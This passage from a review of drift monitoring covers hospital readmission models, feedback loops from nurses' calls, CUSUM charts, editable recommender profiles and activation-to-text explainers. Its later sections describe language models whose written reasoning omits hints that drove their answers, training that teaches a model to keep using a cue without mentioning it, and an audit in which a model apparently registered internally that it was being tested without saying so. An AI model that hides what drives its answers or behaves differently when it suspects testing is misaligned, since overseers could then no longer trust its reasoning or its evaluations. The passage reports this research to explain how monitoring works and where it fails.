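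The speed of the drift set the upper limit on lead time. Across 150 runs, lead time correlated at 0.79 with the time between the start of the drift and the failure. Lead time also depended on the kind of explanation. A score based on whether deleting a link would flip the prediction raised its alarm seven steps too late, because it changes only when the predictions are about to change.

Simple monitors on the graphs themselves performed well against the attribution monitors. One compared the number of links per point with that in the original data. With each monitor's threshold set just high enough to avoid false alarms on the harmless change, this monitor gave a median of 8 steps' warning across all the harmful runs, compared with 3 for the first attribution monitor and 5 for the pair. It also detected the background change in every run. A monitor on the classifier's uncertainty never gave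 advance warning.

The argument for attributions is that they help more in finding the cause of drift. In a separate test, Szandala and Raczkowski added a decoy pattern that faded on the same schedule as A but was unrelated to the right answer. They then ranked the links by loss of importance, and 62 percent of the top-ranked links mattered to the classification. A ranking based on the graphs alone put only decoy links at the top. They recommend using both kinds of monitor.

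### From staged drift to real drift

The same researchers also tested the monitors on real Bitcoin transactions, which the classifier had to label as legal or illegal. They simulated drift by first removing well-connected points and later making illegal transactions resemble legal ones. The first attribution monitor raised an alarm in all 15 runs, a median of 27 steps before accuracy fell, and raised no false alarms on stable data. The simple monitors gave 30 to 32 steps of warning but raised false alarms in two or three of 15 stable runs.

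The data also contain a real event, the shutdown of an online black market, and none of the label-free monitors gave any warning of it. Before the shutdown, the label sets contained the right answer for 90 percent of all transactions and 68 percent of the illegal ones. Afterwards, the overall rate rose to 93 percent, but the rate for illegal transactions fell to 8 percent. Even a monitor with access to the labels would have missed this failure if it tracked only the overall rate.

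Whether the lead times would carry over to a symbolic layer depends on where the fallback is. If the layer contains two rules that lead to the same decision, a monitor can record that the first applies less often and the second more often while the decisions stay the same. But the fallback may be in the network below the symbols. The hospital's network could recognize that a patient lives alone either from the words "lives alone" or from a missing emergency contact. If doctors stopped writing those words, the network would switch to the contact field, and the symbol's frequency might not change. The warning would then appear only in attributions inside the network, which the symbolic layer was supposed to make unnecessary.

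An alarm with a lead time of zero can still be useful. Szandala and Raczkowski measured lead time from the moment of failure, which they knew because they had all the labels. The hospital has to wait for its readmission figures, so an alarm on the day of the failure would alert it sooner than those figures could, though too late to prevent the first wrong decisions.

Evidence from real deployments is scarce for monitoring in general. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that present a method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only 9 report an evaluation in live use.

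### Why concept drift stays hidden

All label-free monitors share a blind spot that better statistics can't remove. Mougan Navarro's thesis demonstrates it for attributions with a simple example. Take two independent inputs, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At first the outcome is

*Y* = 3*X*₁ + *X*₂

and a model learns this formula. Then the two inputs trade places:

*Y* = *X*₁ + 3*X*₂

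The inputs and outcomes have the same distributions as before. The deployed model still computes 3*X*₁ + *X*₂, so its predictions and attributions don't change. But its typical error has risen from 0 to 2.8, almost as large as the spread of the outcomes, 3.2. The attributions show the change only if someone trains a second model on the new outcomes and compares its attributions with those of the deployed model.

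The argument also applies to symbols, rule activations and constraint violations. A fixed system computes all of them from the input, so if P(*X*) stays the same, their distributions must too. If doctors started using a heart drug that the notes don't mention, every count on the hospital's monitor would therefore still look normal. Mougan and colleagues state that their method can't detect this kind of drift or predict a loss of accuracy.

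A symbolic layer adds a blind spot of its own. Suppose the notes do mention the new drug, but the hospital has no symbol for it. The inputs have changed, and a monitor that counted words would detect a new one. The two symbols stay the same. In general, the symbols can't differ more between two periods than the inputs do:

distance(P₁(*C*), P₂(*C*)) ≤ distance(P₁(*X*), P₂(*X*))

*C* stands for the symbols and *X* for the inputs, and the distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event. With unlimited data, a monitor on the inputs would therefore never miss a change that shows up in the symbols. In practice data are limited, and a few named symbols are easier to test and understand than thousands of words or pixels. The hospital could monitor both. If the words change and the symbols don't, someone should read a sample of notes to check whether the list of symbols is missing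 something.

A monitor with access to outcomes can also identify the features behind a loss of accuracy. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model's error falls when it can use a given feature alongside various sets of other features. If this benefit differs between an old and a new window of data by more than chance would explain, the monitor reports drift and identifies the feature. The method uses the same Bonferroni correction as the hospital example. After the heart drug arrived, such a monitor might detect that "heart failure" had become less useful for predicting readmission. It would need the outcomes of patients discharged at least thirty days earlier, including those whose outcomes the nurses' calls had changed.

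## Monitoring when the system's decisions change the outcomes

Outcomes that the nurses' calls have changed can make a good model look bad and a bad model look good. Take a group of patients with a predicted readmission risk of 40 percent. The nurses reach 75 percent of them, and a call halves the risk. If the prediction is right, patients without a call return at a rate of 40 percent and the others at 20 percent. The rate for the whole group is

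0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%

An analyst who compared this with the predicted 40 percent would conclude that the model overestimates risk. If the patients then became sicker and their risk without a call rose to 60 percent, the observed rate would be 37.5 percent, and the outdated prediction of 40 percent would look nearly right.

| Situation | Without a call | With a call | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
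| The prediction is right | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Patients have become sicker | 60% | 30% | 37.5% |
| A new drug cuts every risk by a quarter | 30% | 15% | 18.8% |
| Nurses reach only half the patients | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Calls no longer help | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The model looks most accurate when the calls no longer help. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows this more generally. If a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment, the model is not useful for deciding on treatment, because patients at each level of predicted risk fare the same as before. AUC can also mislead, staying high while a model harms patients or falling because treatment has brought high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's.

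Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, produced such a false decline with a published hospital model. They edited the records as if doctors had treated more of the patients the model flagged and had prevented some of the bad outcomes. The AUC dropped significantly as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model had not changed. In a separate simulation, they raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points. This distorted the model's sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes it had flagged) by about 40 percent and its positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who had the bad outcome) by about 65 percent. They warn that hospitals might retrain or abandon a model because its measured performance fell when it helped doctors prevent bad outcomes.

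### Monitoring only the patients without a call

Patients who don't get a call still show the risk the model is supposed to predict, so the hospital could monitor only them. But who is in this group depends on how much the nurses trust the model.

Suppose 200 patients have a 40 percent risk of returning and another 200 have a 20 percent risk. At first the nurses call 90 percent of the high-risk patients and half of the low-risk ones. Of the 120 patients they don't call, 28 return, a rate of 23 percent. Then the nurses come to trust the model less and call half of each group. Of the 200 patients they don't call now, 60 return, a rate of 30 percent. A monitor on this rate could raise an alarm even though no patient's risk had changed.

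Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* by comparing untreated patients only with others who have the same predicted risk. In the example, the rates stay at 40 and 20 percent no matter how many patients the nurses call. The method is valid under either of two conditions.

One is conditional exchangeability:

*Y*(0) ⊥ *A* | *f*(*X*)

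*Y*(0) is the outcome a patient would have without treatment, *A* is the treatment decision and *f*(*X*) is the predicted risk. The condition means that among patients with the same predicted risk, the nurses' choice of whom to call is unrelated to who would have returned without a call. If the nurses also use other information, such as age, the analyst has to group patients by that as well.

Under the other condition, the nurses can use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose half of the patients with a predicted risk of 40 percent are frail, with a true risk of 55 percent, and half are robust, with a true risk of 25 percent. The nurses call all the frail patients and half of the robust ones. The patients they don't call are all robust, so the observed rate is 25 percent, 15 points too low for the whole group. If every patient's risk then rises by 10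 points, the observed rate rises to 35 percent, so the monitor measures the change correctly even though the level is still 15 points too low.

This stops working if the nurses change how they choose patients. If they began choosing at random, the rate among those without a call would rise from 25 to 40 percent with no change in the patients. The hospital can't verify either condition from its records, because they don't show what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment.

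### Adding up the errors

Feng and colleagues follow the untreated patients with a CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", a tool from industrial quality control. In its simplest form, the chart plots

*C*(*t*) = max_{s ≤ t} | Σ_{i=s}^{t} (*y_i* − *p_i*) |

Here *y_i* is 1 if patient *i* returned and 0 otherwise, and *p_i* is the risk of return for patients like patient *i* before any change. Because the start of a change is unknown, the chart computes the total from every possible starting point *s* and uses the largest.

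Suppose five untreated patients each have a predicted risk of 40 percent, and all but the first and fourth return. The errors are −0.4, 0.6, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.6. Adding the errors from the second patient onward gives the largest total, 1.4. Five patients are too few to show a change, but errors in the same direction accumulate. If the true risk has risen to 60 percent, each patient adds 0.2 on average, so 100 patients add about 20. Without a change, the total for 100 patients would usually fall between −10 and 10. Since only a quarter of the group go without a call, the hospital would have to discharge about 400 patients to collect these 100 outcomes.

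The alarm goes off when *C*(*t*) exceeds a control limit *h*(*t*), which changes as patients arrive. To set the limit, software simulates many sets of outcomes for the untreated patients seen so far, assuming that nothing has changed. It then chooses the limit so that the share of simulated charts that have crossed it by time *t* matches a planned rate of false alarms, which might grow to 10 percent by the end of the monitoring period. If the nurses start to call more high-risk patients, the mix of untreated patients changes and the limit changes with it.

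When the hospital doesn't know *p_i*, the method estimates it from an initial period and keeps refining it, using only data from earlier patients to assess each new one. The limits allow for this extra uncertainty.

### How the chart performed

In simulations with a target false alarm rate of 10 percent, the chart raised too many false alarms after a short initial period but met the target after a longer one. How quickly it detected drift depended on how much clinicians trusted the model. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent. This greatly delayed the alarm when the drift was concentrated in high-risk patients, because few of them went untreated, but it made little difference when the risks of low-risk and high-risk patients shifted equally. Ansari and colleagues object that ordinary performance figures are also most distorted when trust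 is high, and that the chart is therefore weakest when hospitals most need it.

Retraining also delayed the median alarm by 80 observations after a large shift. After a small shift, fewer than half of the runs with retraining raised an alarm, and the model had often already adapted. The hospital also has to use different patients for retraining and for monitoring, or the results of one will bias the other.

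Feng and colleagues also tried the chart on the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. A model predicted nausea or vomiting after surgery, and they counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in December 2019, with limits that allowed a 20 percent chance of a false alarm. The chart started to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. By then the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and how healthy they were, and the anesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The alarm did not show which of these changes was responsible.

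The chart raised no alarm for a version of the model that was retrained every ten observations, but monitoring of that version began only in October 2020, months after the shift seems to have started. The study was also retrospective, and the model had not influenced the clinicians' decisions, so it shows how the chart works on real records but not inside a feedback loop.

### Choosing what to monitor

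Another way to correct for treatment is to give more weight to patients who represent many others. In the example with 400 patients, only one in ten high-risk patients went without a call at first, so each of these 20 counts ten times. Each of the 100 low-risk patients without a call counts twice. The weighted readmission rate is 30 percent, which is the correct rate for all 400 patients if nobody had been called. But large weights make the estimate unstable. One more readmission among the 20 high-risk patients would raise it by 2.5 percentage points.

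Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, built such weights into a CUSUM chart for a readmission model. In their case study, clinicians can book a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. For patients whom the model flags and who get no follow-up, the chart plots

*C*(*t*) = max_{s ≤ t} Σ_{i=s}^{t} (*c* − *r_i*/*π_i*)

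The sum covers all flagged patients. *r_i* is 1 if patient *i* had no follow-up and returned, and 0 otherwise. *π_i* is the patient's probability of getting no follow-up, and *c* is the lowest acceptable positive predictive value. With *c* at 0.38 and *π* at 0.25, each flagged patient adds −0.02 on average if the untreated risk is 40 percent. If that risk falls to 30 percent, each adds 0.08 on average and the chart rises. If it rises to 60 percent, this chart does not signal, because more of the flagged patients would return without follow-up. The full plan therefore also monitors the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not return.

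The 2023 study compared three things a hospital could monitor, using data from either ordinary care or a trial that randomly assigns follow-up.

| What the hospital monitors | Needed with data from ordinary care | Needed with random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | A record of everything that affects both treatment and outcome; some treated and some untreated patients of every kind; an initial study of who gets treated | Some chance of either treatment for every patient |
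| Predictive values in chosen subgroups | The same, plus a minimum value for each subgroup | The same, plus a minimum value for each subgroup |
| Overconfident risk predictions in any subgroup | A record of everything that affects both treatment and outcome | No extra assumption |

A prediction is overconfident if it is more extreme than the true risk, such as 10 percent when the true risk is 30 percent. Checking for this requires no weights, because the monitor compares each patient's outcome with the risk predicted for the treatment that patient received.

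The researchers simulated twelve kinds of drift and also tested a monitor that did not correct for treatment. This monitor was the fastest to detect drift that affected all patients, partly because its figures had already dropped when the model went into use, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Among the corrected monitors, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the drift. Its alarms are harder to interpret because they can come from a small subgroup whose predictions were wrong from the start.

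Random assignment sped up detection of drift in outcomes among patients who received follow-up, but slowed it among those who did not, because fewer patients went without follow-up in the trial than in ordinary care. The simulations did not cover cases where clinicians act on information missing from the records.

### Estimating the size of the error

A CUSUM alarm doesn't tell the hospital how wrong the model has become. Ansari and colleagues estimate this by working out how many bad outcomes the model has prevented:

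PPV without the model's influence = *P*(*D* | *A*) − CE(*M*)/*P*(*A*)

*P*(*D* | *A*) is the observed share of flagged patients with the bad outcome, *P*(*A*) is the share of patients flagged, and CE(*M*) is the model's effect on the overall rate of bad outcomes. Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, each with a 40 percent risk of readmission. The nurses call 150 of them, which lowers each one's risk by 20 points and prevents 30 readmissions. CE(*M*) is −0.03, and the formula gives 25 + 15 = 40 percent, the flagged patients' risk without the calls.

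The calculation requires a good estimate of how much a call lowers the risk, which requires knowing about every factor that influences both calls and readmissions. Ansari and colleagues suggest that one estimate will often last, because treatment effects change slowly. In the example, if the untreated risk rose to 60 percent and calls still halved it, each call would lower the risk by 30 points. A hospital that still assumed 20 points would estimate the untreated risk at 37.5 + 15 = 52.5 percent, which is too low, but it could still see that 40 percent was out of date.

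The corrected figures closely tracked the true ones in all four of the paper's simulated scenarios, including one where a new lab test also prompted treatment. The method handles only yes/no outcomes and one prediction per patient, and it assumes the model influences clinicians only through its alerts.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

If the hospital decides by lottery who gets a call, any hidden differences between the called and uncalled patients are due to chance. Some patients will miss a call that might have helped them, which Ansari and colleagues consider harder to justify once a model has become part of standard care. Fybish and Susnjak raise the same concern about withholding follow-up in their readmission example. But when nurses have time to reach only 75 percent of patients, choosing those patients by lottery would not reduce the number of calls, although it would stop the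 nurses from putting the neediest patients first.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many cases such a test requires. They assign yes/no predictions at random, before anyone deploys a model, and compare the outcomes. If the outcome rates in the two groups are *a* and *b*, the minimum number of cases in each group is about

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

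In the hospital, if patients were predicted to be at high risk, 75 percent would get a call and 25 percent would be readmitted, compared with 40 percent without calls. The formula gives a minimum of 75 patients per group. If the predictions lowered the readmission rate only to 38 percent, the minimum would be about 4,570 per group. At these minimum sizes, the test detects the effect only about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detection requires about twice as many patients.

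Gower-Winter and Krempl also used data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section but had no detectable effect in the women's. The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52 percent of samples of 100,000. The test can also miss an effect that helps some people and harms others, because it compares only averages.

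A hospital that refuses to randomize may be able to estimate the effect of its calls by comparing patients just above and just below its risk threshold. If staff call everyone with a risk of 30 percent or more and nobody else, patients at 29.9 and 30.1 percent are nearly identical except for the call. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) extends this comparison to models and thresholds that change over time. Its method calculates the score each patient would have received under earlier versions, so a hospital would have to keep those versions. In a simulated prevention program, a referral raised attendance by 24.7 percentage points for patients at the threshold, and the method estimated 24.0. The result applies only near the threshold, and the method requires scores close to the threshold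 on both sides. The invented hospital's original table can't provide those scores because it has only four possible risks.

### Separating the system's own drift from outside drift

Random assignment shows whether predictions affect outcomes. A deployed system can also change which cases arrive, and ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish this change from one with an outside cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduced the CheckerBoard method, which looks for changes that follow the predictions.

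Suppose a bank suspects that approving some applicants attracts others like them. To test this, it approves applicants in one income range and rejects those in another for a set period, then swaps the two. If the bank is right, applications should increase in whichever range it is approving. Changes with an outside cause, such as a recession, would be unlikely to follow the swaps.

In simulations, CheckerBoard usually detected feedback unless it was weak, and it raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs without feedback. A standard detector that monitors the inputs also detected the drift when the model caused enough of it, but could not identify the cause. A detector that monitors the model's error rate never detected it, because the feedback did not make the model less accurate. CheckerBoard failed on credit card data in which only 0.17 percent of cases were fraud. It also has to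 run before the model and its data settle into a stable state, because after that there is no drift left to detect. The main drawback is that the bank must deliberately make some wrong decisions.

Outside drift can have several causes. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less or because a software fault replaces their activity with zeros. One method of estimating the F1 score (from 0 to 1) without outcomes assumes that the customers have changed. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when they had changed and by 0.16 when the fault was the cause. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.41 when the customers had changed and by 0.05 when the fault was the cause. So even after a hospital has corrected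 for its calls, it still has to find out whether the patients or only their records have changed.

### What logged symbols add

A symbolic layer can record the symbols and the line of the table behind every recommendation, so analysts can compare patients who share the same symbols. For example, among patients with heart failure who live alone, some got a call and others didn't. Analysts could estimate the current untreated risk from the readmission rate of those who got no call, and the effect of the calls from the difference between the two groups' rates.

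This is an inference from how the methods above work. No published study appears to have tested a monitor on symbols inside a live or simulated feedback loop. The detection methods that Fybish and Susnjak review, such as hold-out groups and CheckerBoard, don't rely on symbols. Naveed and colleagues list the data that production monitors use, including predictions, outcomes and human feedback, but they don't list symbols as a separate category.

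The comparison is fair only if, among patients with the same symbols, nothing else that affects readmission influenced who got a call. It would be fair if a nurse ran out of time, but not if the nurse skipped patients who seemed well. The log contains the system's reason for recommending a call, which may differ from the nurse's reason for making one. The symbols may also leave out relevant factors. Ansari and colleagues point out that prediction models rarely include everything that affects both treatment and outcome, because their designers had a different goal. For example, a patient who doesn't speak the nurse's language may be both less likely to get a call and more likely to return.

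Strict use of the table creates the opposite problem, because patients with the same symbols all get the same treatment, leaving no differently treated patients to compare. The method needs differences in treatment that come from outside the layer and are unrelated to the patients' health, such as those a lottery creates.

Sometimes the symbols add nothing to the predicted risk. Each line of the hospital's original table has a different risk, so grouping patients by risk or by symbols produces the same four groups. Symbols become useful when different combinations have the same predicted risk but staff treat them differently. Suppose a larger table gives a 40 percent risk both to frail patients with family and to robust patients who live alone, and the nurses mostly call those who live alone. The patients without a call will then be mostly frail. If the frail patients' actual risk rises to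 60 percent, grouping by predicted risk will make the increase look as if it applied to everyone in the 40 percent group, while grouping by symbols will show which patients' risk changed.

Leakage can reverse the apparent effect of an intervention. In the earlier example, the screen showed the same symbols for frail and robust patients, but the system used the decimals to give the frail patients a risk of 50 percent and the robust ones 20 percent. Only the frail patients therefore got a call. If a call halves the risk, 25 percent of the frail patients return, compared with 20 percent of the robust ones. An analyst who matched patients on the displayed symbols would conclude that the calls do harm. If the exact decimals were logged, the analyst could tell the two groups apart, but would have no similar patients who were treated differently to compare.

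A wrongly learned symbol does less damage here. Suppose "lives alone" records whether the patient uses a walking frame. If staff act only on the recorded value, grouping patients by that value still gives a fair comparison, although the groups are mislabeled. The comparison stops being fair if a nurse skips the call because they have learned that the patient lives with a daughter.

If the nurse corrects the symbol first, the log contains both values, and analysts can account for what the nurse knew. Giving staff a place to record what they know may be the most useful thing a symbolic layer adds to causal monitoring. A hospital could also add a form for this to an ordinary risk score, but the entry would not update the prediction. Bogani and colleagues found that people tend to leave wrong symbols uncorrected, so the record would be incomplete either way.

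Named variables can also help diagnose why performance has dropped. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that first tests whether any sizable subgroup has had a large drop in performance, and whether covariate drift or concept drift caused it. It then tests which variables could explain the drop. In experiments on real data, targeted repairs based on the results reduced the drop. SHIFT keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so a small sample can leave many candidates.

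In the hospital, such a test might identify heart-failure patients who live alone as the group whose readmissions no longer match the predictions. It would not show whether the calls or a new drug had caused the change. To find out, the hospital would have to compare patients in the group who got a call with similar patients who didn't. If only the patients who got a call return less often than predicted, the calls are the likely cause. If readmissions have also fallen among the others, something else has changed.

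## Written reasoning and written profiles as the intermediate layer

The comparisons in the hospital's log depend on every patient having the same two symbols. A language model doesn't need a fixed set of symbols. It can read a discharge note, write a paragraph of reasoning about the patient (called a chain of thought), and then estimate a risk. Language models also write plans, computer programs and short profiles of users, all of which people can read.

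Free text has no fixed vocabulary, so the model can mention a missed prescription, which the hospital's two symbols leave out. But it might also describe one patient as "living alone" and the next as having "nobody at home", so a drift monitor can't just count symbols. It needs a second model to sort the phrases, and the counts may change because the first model has started to write differently.

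The text also doesn't have to determine the answer. Write *r* for the reasoning, *x* for the note and *y* for readmission. The model's prediction is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ_r *p*(*y* | *r*, *x*) × *p*(*r* | *x*)

In a symbolic layer, the first factor contains only the symbols. Here it also contains *x*, because the model still has access to the note when it produces the answer. If a nurse changed "lives alone" in the paragraph and had the model continue from there, the risk might fall or stay the same. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that tested the faithfulness of Claude, Anthropic's language model, by cutting its reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it.

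Code is an exception. If the model writes a program and the hospital uses the program's output as the risk estimate, the decision does depend on the text. A nurse can correct a value in the program and run it again. The model may still have misread the note when it chose the values, so grounding remains a problem. A plan gives a weaker guarantee, since the model may depart from it, but people can compare the plan with a log of what the system did.

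### How often the reasoning mentions what drove the answer

To measure faithfulness, researchers usually add something that could influence a model's answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. For example, they give the model the same question with and without a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. If 40 of 100 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the faithfulness rate is 25 percent.

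In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the study found rates as low as 25 percent for some types of hint.

How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* cites a test by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. If models rarely mention the cues that give them right answers, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong before the researchers hid it, people monitoring for drift won't learn from the reasoning that the models depend on those cues. Hints in logic puzzles are only a rough stand-in for such cues, though.

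Results from 2026 suggest that some of the missing information is inside the network before the model writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites experiments in which Mirtaheri and Belkin probed a network's internal activity. Probes applied before the first word of reasoning were as good at predicting whether the model used a hint as a language model that read the entire text. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the language model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study in which models settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning.

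Hint tests may understate how useful written reasoning is. A model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without working anything out in writing. On a long problem, it may need the text to keep track of intermediate results, so more of the computation has to appear there.

But newer models rely less on written reasoning. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The same monitor may therefore miss more when it is used on a newer model.

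### When readers' judgments become training data

Training can make the text less informative if developers reward or penalize what it contains. Suppose 100 of a model's answers depend on a forbidden cue, and the reasoning mentions the cue in 80 of them. Developers penalize every answer whose reasoning mentions it. Training then rewards the model equally for no longer using the cue and for still using it without mentioning it.

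| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that depend on the cue | 100 | 40 |
| Reasoning mentions the cue | 80 | 10 |
| Share the monitor catches | 80% | 25% |

In this invented case the training did some good, since the model's actual use of the cue fell by 60 percent. But the monitor's count fell by 88 percent, so the developers would overestimate their success, and they would have a worse monitor for the next problem.

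This is a feedback loop like the hospital's. Developers act on what they read, which changes the text they read next. They may also put pressure on what the reasoning contains without intending to hide anything, for example by rewarding it for being short or polite. Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training protects the text from this pressure, but then developers can't train directly against the faults the monitor finds.

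### Profiles that users can edit

*SteerEval* (2026) describes recommenders that represent each user with a written profile instead of the usual long list of numbers, so users can read the layer that describes them. A language model might write the profile from a user's reviews or viewing history, and a later stage turns it into recommendations. According to *SteerEval*, most studies find these systems about as accurate as existing ones, and sometimes better. Users can also edit their profiles. In examples from *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a user can delete a dislike that the system wrongly inferred or add an interest in horror movies.

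A profile that seems accurate to the user may still lead to poor recommendations. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak correlation between how well people thought a profile represented them and how well its recommendations performed. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) warns that readable profiles may also reveal sensitive preferences and can inherit biases from the language model that wrote them.

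Instagram has put a version of this into wide use. Its *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced Your Algorithm, first for Reels, its short videos, and later for its Explore page. Users can see topics the system has inferred about them, and add or remove topics. Meta's *User Control* describes the feature as a way for people to enter topics they want to see more or less of.

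*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes the system behind it. A language model proposes interests based on a user's recent activity. Software then searches the user's history for supporting events, such as videos watched, and filters out proposals with too little support. The user sees a ranked selection of the rest. If the user adds "painting" or removes "reality TV", the system stores that edit separately from its own inferences, and the edit overrides them until the user changes it. New data can't silently undo the edit, as it could if the hospital refitted its table.

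Each interest also has a fixed identity that doesn't depend on its wording. The system uses this identity to search for videos, rank them and count how many the user has recently seen. This solves the counting problem of free text, but the layer is not a bottleneck. The rest of the recommender still uses numbers that nobody can interpret, and most designs of this sort also use those numbers to make recommendations.

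In Meta's review, 393 users rated 7,261 of the displayed interests and judged about 88.5 percent correct. The most common reason for rejecting an interest, given in 41 percent of rejections, was that the user had viewed such content without being interested in it. This is the gardening problem described earlier, in which clicks are mistaken for interest. Checking the user's history can't reveal this error, because the user did view those videos, so the user has to correct it.

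Stricter checks make the profile more precise but less complete. Requiring three supporting events instead of none raised the share of correct interests from 69.9 to 77.4 percent, judged against a reference profile written by a language model. It also cut the share of reference interests that the profile included from 46.2 to 28.7 percent.

### Do the edits change what people see?

When a nurse corrects a symbol in the four-line table, the risk is certain to reflect the correction, but Guo and colleagues had to measure whether edits on Instagram had any effect. Among users who declared new interests and then viewed more than ten videos that day, the average user received a matching video for 79.6 percent of those interests on the same day.

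Some of those videos would have appeared without the control, so the researchers measured its contribution by randomly assigning users to five versions of the system, each with one more component removed than the last.

| Component removed | Loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Higher ranking for matching videos | 8.7 points |
| Reserved places near the top of the feed | 11.1 points |
| Dedicated search for matching videos | 13.7 points |
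| All of them | 33.5 points |

Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that about 46 percent of new interests would have received a match without any of these components. This estimate is approximate because the two measurements used slightly different definitions. The share attributed to each component also depends on the order in which they are removed. Still, random assignment makes this good evidence that adding an interest changes the feed.

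Removing an interest works less completely. In a separate randomized test, the researchers added a step that demotes videos similar to the ones a user has rejected. Suppressed interests reappeared on the same day 11.8 percent less often than with the existing filter, but some still came back.

People reacted in mixed ways to recommended videos that matched an interest they had declared. They liked 11.55 percent of these videos, compared with 9.90 percent of their other recommendations. But they were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip the matching videos within three seconds, and they spent 10 percent less time on each. These comparisons were not randomized, so the videos may have differed in other ways.

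The edits enter the feedback loop. After a user adds "painting", the system finds painting videos, and the user's reactions to them become ordinary training data. Guo and colleagues designed it this way so that the recommender would learn to find suitable ones by itself. But a user who added "painting" out of curiosity will see more painting videos and watch some of them, so the edit itself helps create a record that looks like a lasting interest.

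The system limits how far this can go by counting how often a user has recently been exposed to each interest and promoting it less when the count is high. In a six-day randomized test, a faster and recalibrated version of this control reduced a measure of topic flooding by 15.4 percent. Neither this result nor same-day delivery shows whether editable profiles improve the loop over months. A company could test that by giving profile-editing controls to randomly chosen users and, months later, asking users with and without the controls to rate the interests the system had inferred in the meantime.

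### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach leaves the system unchanged and translates its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input, into plain language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models. A verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a short description. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation, producing an estimate *ĥ*. Training makes the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* as small as possible. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

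FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a system that always returned the average would score 0. Three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and the descriptions helped diagnose a problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that they suggested early versions of the model were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, though nothing in the prompt pointed to that. This led Anthropic to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

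People can also edit the descriptions to change what the model does, though the result is less certain than with a symbolic layer. In one experiment, Claude was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to "mouse", reconstructed activations from both descriptions and added the difference to the model's internal activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

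Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, and that the description can still be wrong about what the activation does. In the hospital example, suppose every patient who lives alone also uses a walking frame, and the network's activation records only the frame. A verbalizer that wrote "lives alone" would still allow perfect reconstruction, so training would not correct this error, which has the same structure as a reasoning shortcut.

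Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their case studies with other methods, including the verse experiment. Šekrst and Geld argue that these tests show that an internal state matters, but not what that state is. The audit found signs that Claude internally registered that it was being tested but didn't write this down. Making the prompts more realistic changed those signs as expected, but the same would happen if the activation represented only that a prompt looked artificial.

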